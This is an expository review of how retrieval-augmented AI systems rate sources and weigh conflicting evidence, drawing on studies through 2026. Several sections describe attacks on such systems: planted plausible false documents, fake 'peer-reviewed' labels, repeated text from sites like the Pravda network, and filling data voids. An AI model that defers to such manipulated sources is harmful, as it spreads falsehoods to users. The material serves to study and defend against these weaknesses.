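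In a test of this approach with ten queries on 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But "relevant" here meant on topic, so the gain doesn't show that the system found more accurate documents. The gain probably arose because most of the on-topic documents came from highly rated types of source.

The corpus also contained ten misleading documents written to match the queries, which allow a more direct test. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and rose for two of the queries, even though all ten were labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", which the method penalizes. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that anyone could escape the penalty by giving a misleading document the label of a better source, and documents with such labels were harder to suppress in their tests.

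The results also depend on how far apart the priors are. On four of the queries, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.55 when the highest and lowest priors differed by 0.25, and to 0.80 when they differed by 0.65. Sources of the same type also get the same prior. The small study that the seller cites appeared in a journal, so it would get the same 0.95 as the large trial, even after the small study was retracted.

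### Reliability estimated from agreement

Hand-set priors need someone to set them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead estimated reliability by comparing sources with one another. Their system turns claims in the corpus into questions and answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. At first, every source has an equal vote on each answer. The system treats the winning answers as correct and computes ŵ, the share of a source's answers that agree with them. It then repeats the vote with weights

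v = Nŵ − 1

until the weights settle. N is the largest number of different answers there could be, which is the number of sources. A source that picked one of N answers at random would have ŵ = 1/N and so a weight of zero.

In one of their examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* was due. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A simple majority vote chooses 2018. But the two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, while the correct one had 0.89. If each vote is weighted by N × reliability − 1, with N = 6, 2018 scores 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 scores 4.34.

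The estimates for three real sources came fairly close to fact-checkers' estimates. Two politicians scored 0.175 and 0.539, against 0.165 and 0.606 from a fact-checking site, and an account that posts breaking news scored 0.660 against 0.738. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle with specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. A new migraine drug would be such a topic.

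Their experiments also show that reliability can't replace the other criteria. The system's accuracy was 68.9% when it consulted the four most reliable of 1,000 simulated sources, whether or not they had relevant material. It was 76.8% when the system consulted the four most reliable sources that had relevant material.

In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the retrieved passages directly. They assume that most passages have embeddings close to that of an unobserved true document, and they score a passage as more credible the closer its embedding is to that document's. Using these scores raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 59.7% to 64.3% on Natural Questions. On another dataset, however, one version of the method lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6%.

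Adila and colleagues warn that the method can fail when more than half the passages are unreliable, but they consider this rare. It may not be rare for disputed treatments, given how many harmful pages BM25 retrieved at TREC. Relying on closeness also favors copied text. If the system retrieves a seller's page, a news story that rewrites it, and the trial report, the wording shared by the first two will count as agreement and the trial report will appear to be the outlier.

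Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that relations between documents reveal consistency or conflict but not reliability. Their method gives each document a trust score τ between 0 and 1. Two documents that support each other incur a penalty of (τ₁ − τ₂)², and two that contradict each other incur (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)². If a trial and a seller's page contradict each other, scores of 0.9 for the trial and 0.1 for the page incur no penalty, but neither do the reverse scores. Human feedback on either document determines which gets the higher score, and the effect spreads through the network to documents that nobody has rated. The system then ranks documents by a weighted average of trust and similarity.

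Li and Chen report better retrieval and more correct answers, even with sparse and noisy feedback. In two of their three datasets, however, they simulated the sources and put true and false documents in separate ones, so a complaint about one false document correctly counted against everything from its source. Real sources usually publish both true and false documents. Li and Chen also suggest collecting feedback from ratings, clicks and reading time, but these measure what users like, so a popular but unreliable source, such as an astrologer, would score well.

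Journalists look for corroboration from independent sources, and Xie and Ni (2026) apply this idea to model-written summaries in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*. They check each claim against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and revise claims that the evidence contradicts. This is a more cautious use of agreement between sources because it finds doubtful claims rather than certifying sources. It still requires the sources to be independent, which they aren't if the Wikipedia entry is based on the same article.

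### Curated collections and open search

An institution can search only documents it has already approved instead of scoring sources. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared this with open search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A public information service at the University of Iceland had about 670 relevant expert articles, all from 2011 to 2013. A Gemini model answered 287 questions, once from these articles and once from the web. Five social science students with knowledge of European affairs assessed the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

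| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those, publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The difference in accuracy is too small to be statistically significant. The last row is not a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as out of date and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Still, 87 of the 110 flags on web sources were for untrustworthiness, most often because a page was partisan or an opinion piece. Reviewers were judging credibility and didn't have to establish that a page contained anything false. Answers from the web were about as accurate as the others when they addressed the question.

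Answers with flagged sources were about as likely to address the question as answers without them, and they read as well, so a reader couldn't have detected the weak sources from the quality of the writing. The reviewers' overall verdict did partly reflect the weak sources, since reviewers considered 47% of the web answers with a flagged source publishable, compared with 81% of those without one.

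The model's instructions already included a list of trusted websites. When Einarsson and colleagues removed the list in a separate experiment, the share of citations to those sites fell from 21% to 12%. Asking a model to prefer good sources evidently has much less effect than controlling what it can retrieve.

### The case against rating sources

Every method here depends on somebody deciding which sources are good. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their own priors, and the list of trusted websites in Iceland came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project. Einarsson and colleagues note that scrutiny of sources can become editorial control, and mention letting users choose which sites a query may draw on. One defence of ratings is that unrated search isn't neutral either, and that an overseer can at least read and dispute a published list. This defence seems good enough for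 migraine drugs, where people broadly agree on what makes a trial sound, but it is less convincing for a referendum, where the two sides may distrust each other's newspapers.

Wilson's spheres imply that a single rating per source will be wrong for some subjects. A builder could rate each source by subject, but each rating would then rest on fewer examples, and the specialised subjects where readers most need help would have the fewest.

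Trusted sources also make mistakes. A journal published the study that it later retracted, and the Icelandic articles had gone 13 years without an update. Under Bayes' rule, a high rating only sets how much weight a report starts with, so better evidence can outweigh it. But the reader has to see that evidence, and if its source has a low rating, it can fall below the cutoff and not be shown.

This disadvantages new sources most. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give an unknown source a prior of 0.35, lower than a blog's. They also tested a rule that adjusts the priors after each query. It raised the prior for government sources from 0.90 to 0.995 but left the prior for unknown sources unchanged, because it updates only the types of source that reach the top five. The method of Hwang and colleagues is fairer to new sources because it queries every source separately. A new source can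 get a high weight if it covers questions that others also answer.

People who want to mislead can fake a label or take over a trusted account, and Hwang and colleagues mention the risk that periodic ratings would miss a hacked account. This is a reason to verify labels, not to drop them. A system can look up a trial's number in a public register, but the words "peer-reviewed" in a document's metadata don't prove that anyone reviewed it. Unrated search is at least as easy to exploit. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

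The remaining drawback is reduced coverage. Fewer than half of the Icelandic service's curated answers addressed the question. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The TREC scale ranks a useless page above an incorrect one, which suits someone deciding on a treatment better than someone curious about the history of fishing quotas. A service could also search its curated collection first, turn to the open web only when that fails, and label the answers that come from the web. This switch could have been triggered automatically in most cases on the Icelandic system, because 87% of the curated answers that failed to address the question included a statement that the collection didn't have enough material.

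## Which evidence models find convincing

A poor selection does less harm if the reader model corrects for it. Suppose the model receives A (the encyclopedia entry), B (the seller's page) and C (the trial report). With the likelihood ratios from the earlier example, C should easily outweigh B, and the model should answer that the drug probably doesn't work. But a model that favoured confident wording, or whichever passage most resembled the question, would repeat the seller's claim. If the model received A, B and F instead, it would have only its training to weigh against that claim.

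A passage can influence a model more or less than it should. An experimenter can measure its influence by changing the passage and seeing whether the model's answer changes. How much it should influence the model depends on the likelihood ratio, which an experimenter can't determine from the model's behaviour.

### Win rates

Research on this question largely began when Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, set real web pages against each other. They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. This produced 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. A model then received a question with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and had to choose an answer using only that text. A paragraph's win rate is

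WR(p) = contests in which the model gives p's answer / all contests between p and opposing paragraphs

They ran every contest in both orders because passage order influences models, and they scored only paragraphs with at least five opponents. A paragraph with exactly five opponents was therefore in ten contests, and if the model favored it in seven, its win rate was 70%.

The similarity between a paragraph's embedding and the question's strongly predicted the paragraph's win rate for every model except GPT-4. Neither readability nor vocabulary size predicted it. Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared the effects with those of a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the sentence contained no evidence. Adding a sentence that made the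 paragraph's answer obvious also raised it substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect or lowered the win rate.

A reader model with this bias can't correct for a retriever that selects by topic, because both favour the passages closest to the question. The sentence stating the answer may have worked differently, by making a hedged paragraph easier to interpret. Wan and colleagues had already removed paragraphs whose position the model misread, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

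They also asked a model to rate each paragraph's convincingness from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a builder could not have learned what swayed these models by asking them.

The experiment left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so it tested wording and content. It can't show how models treat a source they can identify, except where the text itself named one. The models are also obsolete. They were GPT-4, an early version of Claude, and three open models based on Llama or its derivatives. GPT-4, probably the strongest, did not follow the main correlation, which was an early sign that the bias might weaken.

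### The appearance of rigour

More recent models do respond to how scientific a claim looks. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on invented workplace conversations. Four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers that a company keeps, and one of them could disagree with the rest. The model then gave its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley measured the dissenter's influence as

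influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means the model ignored the dissenter, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one run the others averaged about 82%, the dissenting analyst said 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52 to 55%. The analyst's influence was therefore between 0.82 and 0.91.

Only the dissenter's message varied. A bare figure had almost no influence. A plausible account of the method moved the models most of the way to the dissenter's figure, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. The analyst in the example reported an impossibly narrow 95% confidence interval, from 48.97% to 49.03%, when the interval for 2,400 customers should have been about four points wide.

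When the models reviewed the analyst's claim alone, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst significant weight. Other errors were harder to catch. Even in isolation, no model caught an impossible p-value in a marketing report more than 23% of the time.

Jargon from the wrong field had little effect, so technical language alone didn't persuade the models. They could tell a sensible method from nonsense, but didn't check the numbers against the method. This result doesn't strictly contradict the one from 2024, because estimating a number from a conversation is a different task from choosing between two web paragraphs. But it does mean the older finding isn't good evidence that polish is harmless. If the seller's page described a 12-week study with a precise result, a current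 model might well give it more weight, even if the result were impossible.

Telling models to think critically made no meaningful difference. Telling Opus 4.5 to verify the statistics reduced the influence of impossible figures from 0.67 to 0.43, and of valid figures from 0.68 to 0.63. Pradhan and Goley call the overall outcome blanket scepticism, since models that discounted fabricated figures also discounted sound ones. That seems too harsh for Opus 4.5, where the influence of impossible figures fell almost five times as much as that of valid ones. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference when the instructions listed the exact errors to look for, but a builder would seldom know those errors in advance.

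### Named sources and repeated text

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented facts and sources to study how models treat a source they can identify. They tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Each pair consisted of two tables that differed in one value, such as a person's date of birth. Since the subjects were fictional and both values were plausible, the models could not use prior knowledge to choose between them.

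A model first chose between the values without any sources. It then chose again after the researchers had attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The measure is the change in the probability of answer A:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.62 when A comes from an agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs and presented the tables in both orders.

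The models generally ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, treating popularity as a reason for belief. Academic titles had only a weak effect. When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers mostly agreed with the models' choices but showed stronger preferences. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the answers significantly favoured the opposite source.

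As a starting assumption, the ranking is not unreasonable, and it resembles the reliability weights that builders set by hand. But repetition could reverse it. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts in three ways, and measured how far each arrangement shifted the models from their original preference:

| Evidence against the agency's table | Average shift |
|---|---|
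| The same table twice, from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table, attributed to two accounts | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 points |

Every model came to prefer the social media version in both cases where the table appeared twice. A second account made little difference unless its text appeared separately, while a second copy from the same account had almost as much effect as one from a different account. The models were responding to how often a claim appeared rather than to how many people made it. For the migraine question, a model with this bias would count F as further support for the seller, although F copies B and so adds no evidence.

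Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original gave when the table was not repeated, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In conflicts between an agency and an unattributed table, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

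The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source. It is less clear whether the improvement would carry over to copies found in practice. The copies studied were exact duplicates of tables, which a builder could remove before the model saw them. A news story that rewrites a seller's page is harder to detect as a copy and may also be harder to train against.

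All of those models were fairly small. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, included several of the leading models of 2026 in a test of whether models use what they know about sources. In each scenario, two sources disagreed and the model learned how often each had been right before. The researchers then exchanged the two track records and measured how much the choices changed. In a separate comparison they varied whether the reports came from independent observations. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models:

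| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

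When two reports differ only in their sources' track records, a reader who must choose between them should always pick the one from the source with the better record, so the ideal effect of the exchange is 100 points. GPT-6 Sol achieved this. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source almost every time but did not use that information when choosing. GPT-6 Sol's low figure in the last column may only mean that the track records had already determined its choice.

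On this test, the gap between recognising good evidence and using it persists in some 2026 models and has closed in at least one. Instructions can also affect the gap. Adding an explicit principle for weighing sources increased the effect of track records by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. However, the scenarios stated each source's record and where each report came from, which made the task easier than usual because web pages seldom state either.

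### Documents against what the model knows

Retrieval is meant to override a model's outdated or mistaken beliefs, but a false document can override a correct one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often this happens. They first asked each model a question without documents. Then they supplied a passage in which they had changed the answer to a wrong one of the same type, for example replacing *Tomb Raider* with *Uncharted*. The misleading rate is

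misleading rate = questions on which the model switches to the planted answer / questions it answered correctly without documents

Restricting the rate to questions the model had answered correctly keeps its earlier mistakes from counting as harm done by the document. The researchers used two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the soft one let it rely on its own knowledge when the two conflicted. These are the rates on a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false answer in the passage:

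| Model | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Average of seven models available through APIs | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four trained search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Stronger models resist false documents better, but even when GPT-5.6 was free to disagree, it gave up about one correct answer in twelve. Its rates were similar on US medical licensing exam questions, at 21.4% and 9.8%.

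The search agents did worst, possibly because reinforcement learning rewarded them for answers they found in documents and so taught them to defer to documents. Zhou and colleagues caution that the comparison can't establish this, because the agents differ from the other models in more than their training. They also switched off live search, so the agents couldn't look for other sources, as they might otherwise have done.

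Giving up a correct belief isn't always a failure of reasoning. A model that never deferred to documents would gain nothing from retrieval, and the strict instruction explicitly requires deference. The harm it causes would be justified if it also helped models correct their own mistakes when the documents were right. In a separate check with 500 questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, the strict instruction mainly made the models more obedient. It raised the rate of harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 points, without a clear gain in corrections.

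A model could still warn its user by expressing less confidence when the evidence is weak. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do this. They took the probabilistic definition of relevance as the standard and the model's confidence as the probability. GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
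|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half the sentences of that explanation | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Correct explanation plus sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradicting sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Correct explanations raised the model's confidence, as they should. Irrelevant explanations should have left it unchanged, but they lowered it even more than contradictory sentences did. When the model received the correct explanation along with sentences denying parts of it, its confidence stayed almost as high as with the explanation alone. This did little harm here because accuracy also stayed high, but a person who saw only the stated confidence would not have known that the evidence conflicted.

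Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence while keeping the correct answer in it. Both models expressed more confidence when the passage came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but they weren't more accurate, and in some comparisons they were less accurate. These models are old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Still, the results are a reason for an overseer not to treat a confident answer as a sign of strong evidence.

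### Planted answers

One plausible false document can mislead a research agent, even though the agent can look for more evidence and a model that must answer from a fixed set of passages cannot. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the accurate records and the search tool the same and added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. The accuracy of an agent built on GPT-5.4 fell by 48 points. The paper attributes this to "verification inertia", meaning that agents do not consistently find and compare the underlying records when a direct answer is available. The false pages in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) likewise contained no hidden commands to the agent and only had to be relevant and look credible.

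People have begun to publish such pages on the real web. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how the British think tank Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded this supposed human rights group, which the EU and the US have sanctioned. Demos took 50 claims from the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. The models endorsed the claims or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of responses, discussed the subject without warning about the source in 30.9%, and rejected the claims in some way in 52%.

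Miller (2026), the study's lead author, explains in *AI Manipulation* that the models cited the operation's material through 437 different links on a network of sites, which made one source look like many. The pages contained many statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution. The material matched both weaknesses found in the laboratory. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave weight to repeated text, and those that Pradhan and Goley tested gave weight to figures without checking them.

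Miller calls the five models frontier models, but those Nilsson-Julien names include GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, which are small or old. OpenAI replied that its model had been available only to developers and had since been retired. The 16.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to what users of current assistants see. Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions, but objects that this doesn't show that anyone designed the sites for AI. Miller's best evidence of design is that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but many ordinary websites are just as open.

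A similar dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Meduza (2025) reports that NewsGuard concluded the network targets the data chatbots retrieve, not human readers.

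Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation much less often than NewsGuard had reported. They put 13 prompts based on such disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 responses. Of these, 5% supported the false claims and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing or qualifying the claim. They fault NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. Their own test was small and ran on a single day in April 2025.

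Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to data voids, subjects with little credible material, rather than to deliberate manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can find a void and fill it, or create one. The Cipher Brief quotes leaked documents that describe a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and to shape what AI systems will later know about the war in Ukraine, which is evidence of intent but not of success.

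A void also prevents the reader model from correcting the selection. If the only pages on a subject come from one network, a topical retriever will return them, a filter that checks for answers will pass them, and the model can only decline to answer or rely on its training.

Voids are easy to create because a newly invented falsehood has not yet been refuted. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that plants false stories for AI systems to find. DuckDuckGo's AI summary once told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The web had plenty of reliable news about Trump, but presumably no article saying that he did not have rabies.

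## Relevance as a property of a whole set of evidence

True pages can mislead, as planted false ones do. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a drug, and the corpus contains five sound reports on its benefits and one on its side effects. A system with room for three reports may well choose three on the benefits. Each is true, relevant and from a reliable source, but the patient learns nothing about the side effects.

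The usual ways of applying the criteria don't prevent this, because they score each passage without regard to what else the model will see. In their tutorial on utility, Zhang and colleagues note that most research makes this simplification to keep labelling and training manageable. But a passage's usefulness can depend on the other passages shown with it. A passage that is redundant beside some may supply the missing step of an argument beside others.

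### Ranking one document at a time

The classic rule for scoring documents separately is the Probability Ranking Principle, under which a system ranks documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance to the user who submitted the query. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle is justified under certain assumptions and fails without them. The most troublesome is independence, the assumption that one document's relevance does not depend on the others.

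Robertson's paper includes a counterexample that it credits to Cooper, and Li and Zhang (2013), in *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents*, set it out in full. Of 150 people who submit the same query, 100 would be satisfied by any one of documents s1 to s9, and the other 50 only by s10. The system can't tell who belongs to which group. Each of the first nine documents therefore has a probability of 2/3 of satisfying the next user, and s10 has a probability of 1/3. The principle puts s10 last:

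| Ranking | Documents each of the 100 must read | Documents each of the 50 must read | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, …, s9, s10 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| s1, s10, s2, …, s9 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

With the second ranking, each user in the smaller group reads eight fewer documents, and users in the larger group read the same number as before. The principle does not produce this ranking because it uses only the probabilities from before anyone has read anything. A user who rejects s1 must belong to the smaller group, so the probability that s2 will satisfy that user drops from 2/3 to zero, and the probability for s10 rises to 1.

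The probability ranking principle maximises the expected number of relevant documents. If three documents can be shown, s1, s2 and s3 give the average user two relevant documents, while s1, s10 and s2 give 1.67. But the first selection leaves a third of the users with no relevant document, while the second gives every user at least one. The choice depends on whether a second relevant document is worth as much as the first. That varies with the task, as Soergel said of recall. *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992) cites an earlier proof by Gordon and Lenk that, within one decision-theoretic framework, the principle maximises the searcher's expected utility.

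Variety can also make searches longer overall. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) compares rankings for a query that could concern the apple logo, the computer or the fruit, and finds that the shorter search can come from ranking by the principle or from a more varied ranking, depending on the case. A change to Cooper's example shows why. Suppose the smaller group has only five members, and each of the first nine documents satisfies a member of the larger group only half the time, independently of the others. Moving s10 to second place now saves the five users from reading 40 documents in total, but the roughly 50 members of the larger group who rejected s1 must each read one more. Users read the fewest documents in total when s10 is fifth.

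Li and Zhang give two reasons for diversifying a ranking. Users may mean different things by the same query, and documents overlap, so two similar documents are worth little more than one. The second reason applies even when a system has a single reader whose question is clear.

However, finding the best selection is hard. The pipeline described earlier, which cut 20 passages to five, had only 20 scores to compute, but there are 15,504 possible sets of five to compare. Li and Zhang study the general problem of ordering documents to minimize users' average wait for the topics they want. In a simple version, where each user needs any one document from a list of suitable ones, an efficient algorithm can guarantee an average wait of at most four times the minimum. Guaranteeing any smaller multiple is NP-hard, which probably makes it infeasible for large collections, so systems use shortcuts.

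### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard shortcut comes from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, chooses passages one at a time, each time taking the passage d with the highest value of

λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here q is the query, and the maximum is over the passages s already chosen, so the second term penalizes a passage for resembling any one of them. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the formula gives the ordinary ranking by similarity to the query, and at 0 it ranks passages only by how much they differ from those already chosen.

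In the migraine example, suppose that the system has chosen A, the encyclopedia entry, and B, the seller's page. With invented similarities between the passages, the candidates for third place score as follows:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Highest similarity to A or B | Score, λ = 0.7 | Score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, news story rewriting B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.296 | −0.416 |
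| C, large registered trial | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.350 | −0.250 |
| E, methods paper | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.195 | −0.145 |
| D, retraction notice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | −0.080 |

With λ at 0.7, the trial report replaces the news story, and the resulting set is better than A, B and F. With λ at 0.3, the retraction notice is chosen, but only because it is unlike the other passages. A cake recipe with a similarity of 0.05 to the question and to every passage would score higher, at −0.02. MMR keeps such recipes out by reordering only documents that have already passed a relevance threshold, but a threshold strict enough to exclude the recipe might well exclude the notice too.

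Carbonell and Goldstein recommended starting with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewording the query and raising λ to about 0.7. Their evidence was slight. In a pilot study with five undergraduates, most preferred MMR to the standard ranking, and four of the five chose it for a search task. They also used MMR to pick sentences for summaries. The share of relevant sentences did not differ significantly when λ was 1, 0.7 or 0.3, so adding variety did little to reduce relevance in that test.

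The deeper limitation is that MMR treats similar wording as a sign of redundant information. If two research groups test the drug independently and both find no effect, their reports may read almost alike because journals impose a standard format. MMR then penalises the second report as a copy, although it is a replication and deserves full weight.

### Total evidence

A repeat of a trial matters because a belief should rest on everything one knows, a rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) explains the puzzle this rule was meant to solve. Jones is between 50 and 60 years old, and people in that age group have a probability r of living another 15 years. Jones is also between 55 and 65, and that group has a lower probability, s. Both statements about Jones's age are true, yet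 they seem to give Jones two different probabilities of surviving those 15 years. The usual solution is that neither argument uses all the evidence, because the two statements together put Jones between 55 and 60.

Deductive logic does not require considering the total evidence, because new premises can cancel support but not entailment. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes incremental support, which is how much a piece of evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, from overall support, which is the hypothesis's probability given the total evidence. A passage can give incremental support to a hypothesis that remains very improbable overall. A retriever that scores passages one at a time can at best measure incremental support, but the person asking the question wants to know the overall support.

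Suppes was suspicious of the requirement, partly because deduction does without it and partly because nobody follows it. People forecast the weather and climb stairs without listing their evidence, and statisticians sometimes ignore data that would be too unwieldy to use. Suppes argued that a coherent set of beliefs already takes account of everything the believer considers relevant, so no separate rule is needed. But probability theory only explains how to revise a belief once some information counts as evidence, not which of the available information to attend to. Suppes thought this problem did not arise for an omniscient God, or for a machine whose inputs somebody had already reduced to something simple and regular. A reader model is roughly such a machine, except that a retriever reduces its inputs, so the problem Suppes left unsolved now arises during retrieval.

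There is also a positive argument for seeking more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, introduces it with a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are betting on a horse and know that the champion jockey will ride it. One probability of winning is correct relative to that fact, and another is correct relative to everything you know about the race. Ayer asked why you should prefer the second. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that if an observation costs nothing, a rational agent never expects to do worse by making it before choosing. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

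An example shows how the proof works. A doctor thinks the drug has a 50% chance of working. Prescribing it is worth 10 units if it works and −6 if it fails, and not prescribing it is worth zero. Without further evidence the doctor should prescribe, for an expected value of 2. Now suppose the doctor first reads a trial report that will be positive with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Half the time the report will be positive, and prescribing will then have an expected value of 8.4. Otherwise prescribing would have an expected value of −4.4, so the doctor won't prescribe. The expected value of reading first is therefore 4.2. In general, choosing the best act separately for each possible result can't be worse, on average, than choosing one act for all of them.

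The proof has conditions that retrieval tends to violate. Reading more evidence must not in itself make the reasoner worse, but the small Llama model in the utility experiments did worse when it received more passages. The reasoner also needs to know how probable each possible observation is under each hypothesis. When a retriever picks the passages, the observation is that this retriever showed these passages, and the probability of that observation depends on how the retriever selects.

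### The same passages under different rules

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 1 to 16.

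The same thing can happen with research on the drug. Suppose there have been ten independent trials, each of which comes out positive with probability 0.75 if the drug works and 0.25 if it doesn't. A positive trial then multiplies the odds by 3 and a negative one by 1/3. Four are positive and six are negative. From even odds, the full set gives

3⁴ × (1/3)⁶ = 1/9

or odds of 1 to 9 that the drug works, a probability of 10%. A retriever with room for four reports shows three positive ones and one negative one. Multiplying those gives 3³ × 1/3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 90%. All four reports are accurate, answer the question and come from equally reliable sources. The retriever need not have any preference for good news, either. If reports of positive trials state the result in the first line and negative ones bury it, the biases of dense retrievers toward short, early answers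 could produce this selection.

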